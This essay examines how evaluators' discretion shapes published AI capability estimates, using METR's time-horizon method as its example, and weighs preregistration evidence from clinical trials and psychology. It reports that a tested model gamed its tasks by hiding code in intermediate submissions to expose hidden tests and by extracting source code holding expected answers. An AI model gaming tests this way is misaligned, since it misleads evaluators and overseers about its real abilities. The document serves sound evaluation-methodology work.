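# Methodological discretion and preregistration in independent AI evaluations

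## What independent evaluators do and where judgment enters

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours. For that estimate, METR counted every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

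Independent evaluators test AI models they did not build. They include METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against the people who run it. Companies, governments and journalists rely on what these organisations publish. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* called METR's chart of AI progress "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI capabilities.

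The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several jobs for outside evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They may check the developer's own tests, provide expertise that the developer lacks, or apply methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". Evaluators exercise the most judgment when they bring their own methods, with little external constraint. The Forum concedes that the field has no technical standards for testing the most capable models, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

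### Access and its terms

An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or to see more of a model than the public can. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

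Anthropic's terms have been similar, though they have mattered more in some cases than in others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a few weeks later without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic had removed. METR could say that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced in mid-October, before either document appeared, that a METR team was getting access close to an employee's.

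### From task suite to published claim

Methodological discretion is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of running, scoring or analysing a test. Evaluators exercise it at every step between the tasks and the published claim. METR's procedure is the worked example here because METR has described it in unusual detail.

The first step is the task suite, the fixed collection of tasks on which an evaluator tests a model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take humans from one second to about 30 hours. They paid skilled people to attempt most of them under timed conditions. They wrote the 66 shortest tasks before seeing any AI attempt them and tuned the prompt for those tasks on a separate set, so hindsight could not influence those choices. But a suite is always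 a sample, and it sometimes includes few tasks of a given length. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that decided the results of the leading models in 2025. The suite had grown to about 230 tasks by spring 2026, when METR's own statistical analysis identified the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

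Evaluators next choose the test setup, which includes the prompts, tools, agent software, token budget (the amount of text the model may process) and number of attempts. Adjusting the setup so that the model shows what it can do is called elicitation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they pick the agent software, which may be METR's own or the developer's, and fix what they call spurious failures. Deciding which failures are spurious takes judgment, because a model that keeps formatting its answers wrongly might have a poorly designed tool or might be bad at following instructions.

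Then the model attempts the main suite. METR launches six runs, or attempts, per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. About a thousand runs should take a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need repair, and staff restart runs. Staff also check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. If it ran out on the hardest tasks, an evaluator could raise the limit and run them again, or could let the failures stand because every earlier model faced the same limit. The evaluator therefore also chooses when testing is finished, often after seeing some of the scores.

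Software scores most of METR's tasks, but when a task yields a score on a continuous scale, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold for success by hand. Handling cheating, which many researchers call reward hacking, takes more judgment. A model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the task. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual reading, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. Open-ended tasks require still more human judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task in METR's November 2026 update required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none of them useful.

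Evaluators also decide which data to exclude. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training, and an evaluator could reasonably leave them out. Doing so hardly matters for most models, but METR found that it cut the headline estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR kept the public tasks because the model's high scores on them seemed legitimate and Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, but METR's analyst grants that using only the private tasks would also have been reasonable. METR also excludes some human data, basing a task's length on the people who finished it and ignoring those who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for the failures, and the estimates rose by 28 to 47%.

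### The summary number

A statistical model then turns the marks into one figure. METR's figure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which it estimates that a model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. For each AI model, METR fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

where p is the probability of success on a task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon, b is the slope and log is the natural logarithm. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is what makes h the 50% horizon. The slope governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty near-copies of a puzzle do not swamp the result.

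The same curve yields a time horizon for any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives h(1/4)^(1/b). With h = 12 hours and b = 0.6, (1/4)^(1/b) is about 0.099, so the 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours. An evaluator could therefore accurately report either 12 hours, the 50% horizon, or 1.2 hours from the same set of runs. Evaluators also choose the shape of the curve, and Fithian (2026) gets better predictions from a more flexible one in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

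Finally, evaluators decide which figure to lead with, what warning to attach, and whether to publish at all. METR marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable on the suite it was using in mid-2026. Its policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. This is sensible, but METR has to see an estimate before it can decide whether to stand behind it.

### What an evaluator can foresee

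Many of these choices don't depend on what the model does, so an evaluator could make them before the first run. They include the version of the suite, the agent software, the number of runs, the token limit, the success thresholds, the treatment of public tasks, and the curve and success rate for the headline.

Evaluators face other choices only because of something in the results. A model may find a loophole that no one had anticipated, or a task that worked for every weaker model may break when a stronger one takes an unexpected approach. A model may also pass so many of the long tasks that the suite can no longer determine the limit of its abilities.

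Evaluators can only partly anticipate cheating. Before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR already had a rule to mark cheating as failure, but it could not have listed the specific ways the model would cheat. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR also could not have known how much its choice of rule would affect the result, since any sensible rule gives nearly the same number for a model that rarely cheats.

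### Why choosing after the results misleads

Statisticians argue that late choices can do harm even when the people making them are honest. They call the open choices in a study "researcher degrees of freedom", and Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed how these can distort a result even when the researcher runs only one analysis.

The better-known worry is fishing, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the best. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), a later version of the forking-paths argument, describes a subtler problem. In a preregistered test, the analyst fixes φ, the choices such as which cases to exclude, in advance and then computes T(y; φ) on the data y. In the forking-paths case, the analyst also computes a single test, but the choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). Different data would have led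 to different choices that seemed just as natural. The usual error rates assume that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data, which is not true here.

The article's best illustration is a pair of psychology papers published in the same journal in 2013. One claimed that the menstrual cycle changes how women vote, and the other claimed that it changes the colour of the shirts they wear. The two teams used different days for the fertile window and different rules for excluding data. One team reported an effect across all women, while the other reported a difference between single and married women. Each team's decisions look reasonable on their own. Nothing suggests that either team tried analyses until one gave a significant result, and both found statistical significance with the analysis they chose.

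Evaluators mostly publish estimates, not significance tests, but the same problem applies. If a first analysis gives a horizon of 30 hours when the trend suggested 12, the staff will rightly look hard for cheating. They might have looked less hard if it had given 12. Even if each correction is right, the published figures will drift towards what the staff expected, and the error bars will not show this drift. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, which measures sampling variation but holds the rules fixed. Its 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard rule ran from 5 to 40 hours, far below the 270-hour estimate under a different rule.

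How much methodological discretion matters depends on the claim. American Scientist notes that having many possible analyses does less damage when real differences are large and measurement error is small. METR's long-run trend in time horizons is such a claim. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, though the horizons themselves changed considerably. A claim about one new model is much more sensitive to analytic choices, particularly if the model is near the limit of what the task suite can measure or near a threshold that triggers new safeguards. METR (2026), a note on the limits of time horizons, says that METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20% above the previous best.

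Readers can usually guess which result a drug trial's sponsor would prefer, but they can't do the same for an AI evaluator. An organisation that exists to warn the public about AI risks may find an alarming number easier to believe, while staff who have said for months that current models are manageable may favour a reassuring one. Evaluators also need continued access from developers. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, some of which it uses for its research and engineering. Anthropic holds that evaluators should neither own equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. Even an evaluator that meets those criteria needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model. These pressures are not evidence that METR or anyone else has shaded a result, but because they can push in either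 direction, readers cannot correct for bias by adjusting every figure up or down by a standard amount.

### Preregistration

Preregistration, a common remedy in medicine and psychology, means writing down and time-stamping the questions, methods and analysis before seeing the data. Any departure from the plan is called a deviation. A deviation may be an improvement, as when staff discover that a task is impossible to complete, but readers can see that it happened and ask why. Results are called confirmatory if the analysis was fixed in advance and exploratory if it was chosen after seeing the data.

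Exploratory results can be true, and are often the interesting ones, but they need a second test. American Scientist recounts how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they fixed a protocol and analysis, then gathered a large new sample. If the first estimate was right, the replication had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but the result was p = 0.59, which is no evidence of an effect.

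A registered plan for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably have included METR's standing rule on cheating. The 11.3-hour figure would then have been the confirmatory result, and the others would have been exploratory unless the plan had also named them. Registration would not have made 11.3 hours a good measurement. METR published the figures under each rule and said it considered none of them robust.

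## What registration changed in clinical trials and psychology

Medical researchers have publicly registered clinical trials since about 2000, and psychologists began registering their studies in the 2010s. Researchers in both fields have since studied whether registration changes published results and how often studies follow their registered plans.

### How trial teams commit themselves

In a clinical trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to one treatment or another and compare what happens to them. Before enrolling anyone, the team enters the trial in a public registry. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries (Vaccaro 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Each dated entry states the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and which outcomes the team will measure.

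The team also writes a protocol, a much longer document that covers doses, the schedule of visits and the number of patients. It defines each outcome and specifies who decides whether it has occurred, often a committee that does not know which treatment the patient received.

The most important commitment is the primary outcome, the measurement by which the team will judge whether the treatment worked. A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol. If the investigators could choose among these afterwards, a useless drug would have five chances to look effective instead of one. The definition includes when the outcome is measured, because a team that measures blood pressure at four, eight and twelve weeks could otherwise report whichever week came out best. The other measurements are secondary outcomes. The team should report them too, but a good result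 on one of them does not make the trial a success if the primary outcome shows no benefit.

A protocol rarely settles every calculation, so the statisticians also write a statistical analysis plan, which specifies which patients to include, how to handle missing readings and which test to run on the primary outcome. They finish it before unblinding, the point at which they learn who received which treatment. Until then they can look at the pooled data and keep improving the plan, even long after the trial has begun. If they see that a tenth of the patients missed their final visit, for example, they can still choose how to fill the gaps, because they can't tell which choice would favour the drug. In the notation of the forking-paths argument, the choices φ may depend on the pooled data but not on the treatment labels. Since the labels were assigned at random, choices made without them cannot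 systematically favour either treatment.

Laws in the United States and several other places require researchers to register trials, as *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes. CONSORT, a reporting guideline that 585 journals endorse, requires researchers to report every outcome they named in advance. They may change outcomes if they declare each change and give reasons.

### The problem in psychology

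Psychologists had no comparable system when Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported in *False-Positive Psychology* that listening to the Beatles makes people younger. They played 20 undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

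Every number in that report was true, but the researchers had left out that 34 students took part, that some of them heard a third song, and that everyone answered ten further questions. They had also checked for significance after every ten or so participants, with no fixed stopping point. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was smaller and p rose to 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues then measured how much harm this kind of freedom can do. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which both groups came from the same distribution, so that any significant difference was false. A researcher who runs one fixed test on such data gets a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to:

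- 9.5% for a researcher who could report either of two related measures or their average;
- 7.7% for one who added ten people to each group of 20 whenever the first test failed;
- 11.7% for one who could adjust for gender or not;
- 12.6% for one who ran three conditions and could drop any of them.

A researcher who used all four freedoms found a false effect 60.7% of the time. These ordinary-looking choices produced false positives about as often as running 18 independent experiments on pure noise and publishing the best one. The chance that at least one of those 18 would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%.

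The simulation shows what could happen when a researcher takes every opportunity, but not how often researchers do so. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

A few years later, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could (*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, 2015). Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were, on average, half as large as in the originals.

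These numbers don't show that flexible analysis caused the whole gap. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study is more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect. A repeat of a published study will therefore tend to find a smaller effect even if the original researchers fixed their analysis in advance. Replications can also fail because they differ from the original studies in ways that nobody thought mattered.

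The problem extends beyond psychology and beyond the papers of that period. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Judged by statistical significance, about half of the papers replicated (49.3%). But the replication rate depended heavily on the choice of criterion, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 they tried, though they could not apply every criterion to every paper.

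### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Simmons and colleagues wanted authors to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, then to list every measure and condition and show the results with and without any exclusions. They did not ask for preregistration. They sympathised with the idea of a public repository for all studies but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

Psychologists built the repositories anyway, as public archives that time-stamp the plans researchers post. The Open Science Framework, run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, now hosts more than 100,000 public registrations by Vaccaro's count. The practice is mostly voluntary. Some journals print a badge on preregistered papers, which an author can earn without anyone at the journal reading the plan. In 2017 and 2018, the Center also paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a preregistered paper.

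Registered Reports go much further. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can add exploratory analyses to the finished paper, but any changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that parapsychologists used a prototype of the format long before mainstream psychologists did.

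A Registered Report fixes the analysis plan in advance, which limits the authors' freedom to choose a flattering analysis. The journal also accepts the paper before the results are known, so a null result won't stop publication. An ordinary preregistration only limits the choice of analysis, and only if the authors stick to their plan.

### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers the 55 large drug and supplement trials, each costing more than $500,000 a year, that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered before publication, and only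 2 of them (8%) reported a significant benefit.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, these later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. This is the best evidence in the study that registration mattered, because it shows that investigators had favorable results they could have switched to, though it doesn't show that investigators in the earlier trials had switched.

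The design cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot infer a cause. They rule out some rival explanations. For example, the later trials were no less likely to compare the drug with a placebo. But general care of heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new drug to improve outcomes. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

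In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Those teams registered before they published, but mostly after they had designed their trials, so a public commitment at the outset can't explain their results. Five of the earlier trials found that treatment reduced deaths from any cause, and at most one of the later trials did. Because deaths are hard to redefine after the fact, a real drop in such findings would suggest that the later treatments were less effective, rather than that the reporting was more honest, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the drop is real.

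In psychology, registered and unregistered studies appear side by side, which makes it easier to compare studies from the same years. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers, and *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites this comparison as evidence that the format eliminates publication bias. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Scheel's team drew the ordinary papers at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" and recorded whether each paper's authors claimed at least partial support for the first hypothesis they tested.

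Two other teams mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, took the main result of each paper, while Toth and colleagues took every formally stated hypothesis. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers a narrower field, the links between brain measures and psychological traits. Only 26 of its 515 studies mentioned a preregistration.

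Van den Akker and colleagues excluded Registered Reports to see what preregistration does by itself. They took 193 preregistered studies that had earned a badge or a prize and matched each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature.

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues: Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
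| Toth and colleagues: both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz: both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024*: studies with at least one significant link | 81% | 97% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues: preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

The 52-point gap for Registered Reports is too large to dismiss, but much of it may have little to do with fixing the analysis in advance. Journals' preference for positive results filters ordinary papers but not Registered Reports. Authors also choose the format. Many early Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted, and those would have produced plenty of null results in any format.

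The lack of a gap in the last row is also less conclusive than it looks, because the 99% confidence interval is wide. If 68% is the right figure for unregistered studies, the interval allows anything from about 55% to 79% for preregistered ones. That excludes a difference as large as Scheel's but not a drop of ten percentage points. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, it followed the hypotheses in the plan. The others had no plan, so the team counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones that the researchers may not have cared about. This probably lowered the unregistered figure and could have hidden a real difference.

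Van den Akker and colleagues did find that preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants, compared with 116 in studies that were not preregistered. Researchers who preregistered were also more than twice as likely to have calculated in advance how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). These are advantages, though researchers who choose to preregister may just be more careful. Average effect sizes were a little smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36 on a correlation scale), but the difference was not significant. Vaccaro cites this study among the evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results, but it is better read as having found neither.

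*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an attempt to measure quality, in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. This is some evidence against the complaint that fixed plans make research dull. But the Registered Reports' authors had again chosen the format themselves.

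### How often researchers break their plans silently

Registration cannot do much if authors ignore the plan and nobody notices. To see whether this happens in medicine, Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. The team compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial or, if that was unavailable, with the registry entry. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

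Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The trial teams correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online.

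Some of the editors' replies are hard to defend. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but they had published unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registration, which had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

Editors at *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but CONSORT already allows for it by only requiring authors to declare what they changed. The editors were also right that registry entries can be out of date or vague. For one *Annals* trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. But readers need to know when a trial's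 plans conflict.

A count of discrepancies doesn't measure the harm they did, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives or consequences. Many of the changes probably did not affect the conclusion. But Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found a mismatch on the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies checked whether the switches favoured significant results, and in half of the trials they did.

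Psychologists did no better at first. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the papers that carried a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* from 2015 to 2017. Of the 38 plans that came with these papers, 11 were too vague or too hard to locate for a fair comparison. For the other 27 studies, they compared plan and paper on six points, such as sample size, exclusions and analysis, and asked the original researchers to correct any mistakes in the assessment.

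Only two studies followed their plans completely, and one more disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. These deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12), the choices that most easily change a result.

The authors' explanations were mostly mundane, such as a journal reviewer asking for a different analysis, a typing error in the plan, or a detail seeming too trivial to mention. Claesen and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether any authors deliberately hid a deviation. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so authors with vaguer plans were less likely to be counted as deviating. Claesen and colleagues report a similar problem in a review of 20 gambling studies, where the review team could not determine adherence for about 40% of their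 scores because the plan or the paper lacked the information.

This was a small sample from one journal, at a time when few psychologists had written such a plan. Practice may have improved since. In the gambling studies, later plans were more specific and researchers followed them more closely, but 65% of those studies still contained undisclosed deviations.

### Record, checker and sanction

The public record has been useful to outsiders. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. Researchers could count the missing trials because the US drug regulator had records of them. Goldacre and Claesen could detect silent changes for much the same reason, though having a record did not stop authors from making those changes.

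Sanctions have led trial teams to register their trials. Laws require registration, and many leading medical journals made it a condition of publication soon after 2001. The penalty for registering one outcome and reporting another is much weaker. All the mismatched trials that Goldacre's team found had been published in leading journals, and more than half of the correction letters were never published.

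*Psychological Science* rewarded researchers for registering a plan but had nobody check it, with the results that Claesen and colleagues describe. In a Registered Report, the people who approved the plan also read the finished paper. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that this makes deviations much easier to spot. The editor can also refuse to publish if the researchers have abandoned the plan. Registered Reports show by far the largest difference in results in psychology, so most of the effect probably comes from having a checker with power over publication.

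That is an inference from comparing whole systems, because nobody has run an experiment that adds one part at a time. The guarantee of publication may matter as much as the checking, since it removes much of the reason to hunt for a better result. Checkers can also fall short. Claesen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of Registered Reports that found some of the accepted plans were not public, so outsiders could not verify the editors' checks.

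An AI evaluator can copy some of this system on its own. It can post a dated plan before the first run and keep the staff who choose the analysis from seeing the scores. But when it publishes on its own website, no editor compares the report with the plan or can hold the report back.

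## Deciding which evaluations should follow a registered plan

Writing a plan takes time that evaluators could spend on testing, and it is more worthwhile in some evaluations than in others. Clinical trials are only a partial guide, because testing an AI model differs from testing a drug in some ways that strengthen the case for a fixed plan and some that weaken it.

### How testing a model differs from testing a drug

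AI researchers who dislike a result can often run the study again, which trial teams can rarely afford to do. Vaccaro argues that the risk of researchers searching for a good result depends on the cost of another attempt and the number of defensible ways to run the study. Experiments on people offer many choices but are expensive. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. Behavioural experiments on AI agents are both easy to rerun and flexible, so a researcher can try dozens of versions and publish one. Independent evaluations fall in between. A full round of METR's runs is slow enough to discourage repeats, but recalculating a time horizon under a different scoring rule takes little effort. The ease of repeating work therefore strengthens the case for a registered plan, especially for its rules on scoring and analysis.

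A trial usually tests whether a treatment works, whereas evaluators mostly estimate how much a model can do. This weakens the case for a plan somewhat, because evaluators with no significance threshold to cross have less reason to hunt for one particular answer, but they can still choose a flattering estimate. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how far social media posts would spread. When the researchers predicted only whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, they were right nearly 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. They could explain only about 35% of the variation when they used the same data to predict the number of re-posts. A team that tried both could publish the first result as a success and drop the second without running any significance tests. Vaccaro points out that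 a plan can specify an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, as easily as a significance test.

A developer can change a model without changing its name, whereas each batch of a drug contains the same compound. Zhu and Zhang (2026) found in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that a model can give different answers to identical requests even on a single afternoon. New models also differ from their predecessors far more than batches of a drug differ from each other, so a token limit that was generous for last year's model may cut the next one off halfway through a task. These differences weaken the case for detailed plans that carry over unchanged from model to model. But they make a dated record of the model version and test setup more valuable, because it may be impossible to repeat the test later.

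Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can cheat on a test, and evaluators can't list in advance all the ways it might. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue for registration in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. They concede that researchers may not foresee every outcome and that gaps in a plan leave room for flexible analysis. Still, a general rule for scoring cheating is easy to write, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much results can depend on it. The possibility of cheating therefore weakens the case for planning everything, but it is a strong reason to set that rule in advance.

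Trial teams have months to write a protocol, but an independent evaluator may have only days between receiving a model and its release. That leaves little time to plan and none for journal-style review. Carro, Burnell and colleagues say that *PREP-Eval*, their protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, does not suit very short timelines. This weakens the case for writing a new plan for every model. But evaluators can make most of the choices before the model arrives, and a plan may save time later. According to *PREP-Eval*, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

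The model's arrival also gives evaluators a clear deadline for registering a plan, which many researchers lack. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) observe that a clinical trial team must register before it assigns the first patient to a treatment. They see no equivalent moment in NLP research, where most studies reuse existing data. An evaluator testing an unreleased model can register before getting access to it.

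Finally, evaluators keep many tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, which makes registration more awkward than it is for trials, whose protocols can be public. Evaluators can still register a plan, because registries let researchers keep it private until they finish the study. Carro and colleagues also allow evaluators to share the plan with only a trusted third party. Secrecy strengthens the case for a plan, since outsiders who can't see the tasks can't rerun the test to check the result.

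### Objections to registration

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of AI experiments makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how much researchers can search. Horton, Filippas and Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, took the opposite view in 2023. They argued that registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already limit the search, but that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Medical researchers who review published studies face a similar problem, because they can reanalyse the same literature endlessly at almost no cost. Registries for such reviews, such as PROSPERO, now have wide support.

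When experiments are easy to run, researchers can keep trying variations until one gives the result they want, but a sceptical reader can also change the prompt and check. Søgaard and colleagues therefore consider registration less urgent in fields where replication is easy and a false result does little harm. Neither condition holds when an evaluator uses secret tasks to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

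Vaccaro rejects the related objection that publishing code is enough, because published code lets others reproduce the final analysis but does not reveal the prompts, models and settings that the researchers tried and abandoned. Readers would have to search for those alternatives at their own expense, and few will. Independent evaluators also often can't release everything a reader would need.

A more serious problem is that researchers can write a "plan" after seeing the results. In a dialogue between an advocate and a sceptic, Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could look at all ten, notice which of his theories fits, and register only that one. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, but a dishonest researcher could lie about this too. Evaluators of unreleased models have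 a better defence. If the plan's time stamp is earlier than their first access to any version of the model, they can't have fitted the plan to the model's results.

Others worry that fixed plans will discourage unexpected discoveries. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote Gelman and Loken, who said of their own work that their "most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". The standard reply is that researchers can still explore as long as they label the results exploratory. Søgaard's sceptic doubts that this is enough, because supervisors may steer their students towards safe questions if registered work looks more trustworthy. The advocate says he would welcome such a bias, but it would be harmful in AI safety, where part of an independent evaluator's job is to notice behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

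Søgaard and colleagues also show why relabelling needs to be easy. Suppose two researchers both expect a method to beat its rivals, and both find that a rival does better. One reports the rival's success, while the other keeps adding datasets until the favoured method wins. The first researcher has departed from the plan but has told readers something true. Punishing such departures pushes people towards doing what the second researcher did.

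Any single plan is also somewhat arbitrary. An evaluator could reasonably have registered another prompt, token limit or scoring rule, and a result that holds for one combination may not hold for another. Vaccaro accepts this as a limitation. Evaluators can partly address it by registering several versions together with a rule for combining them. For example, an evaluator could commit to reporting one time horizon that counts cheating as failure and another that counts it as success, and say beforehand which will be the headline. Readers would then know that nobody had picked the versions to suit the result, though not what other versions would have shown.

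Registration helps less with negative results. Søgaard's sceptic notes that a researcher can show that a technique works by finding one setting where it does, but showing that it never works would mean ruling out every setting. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities face the same difficulty. One genuine success proves that a model can do something, while a hundred failures might only mean that the test setup was poor. Registering a plan doesn't remove this asymmetry, but if evaluators state in advance how much elicitation they will do, readers can judge how hard the evaluators tried before concluding that the model lacked the ability.

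Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what registration involves. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers must approve the plan, as in a Registered Report, the format van Miltenburg and colleagues favour. Several of the sceptic's complaints, such as the extra work for reviewers, apply mainly to that version. Hofman and colleagues propose a much lighter version, in which a third party only has to time-stamp two short forms. Researchers complete one before they train a predictive model and the other before they test it on data they have set aside. They can declare changes to the first form in the second.

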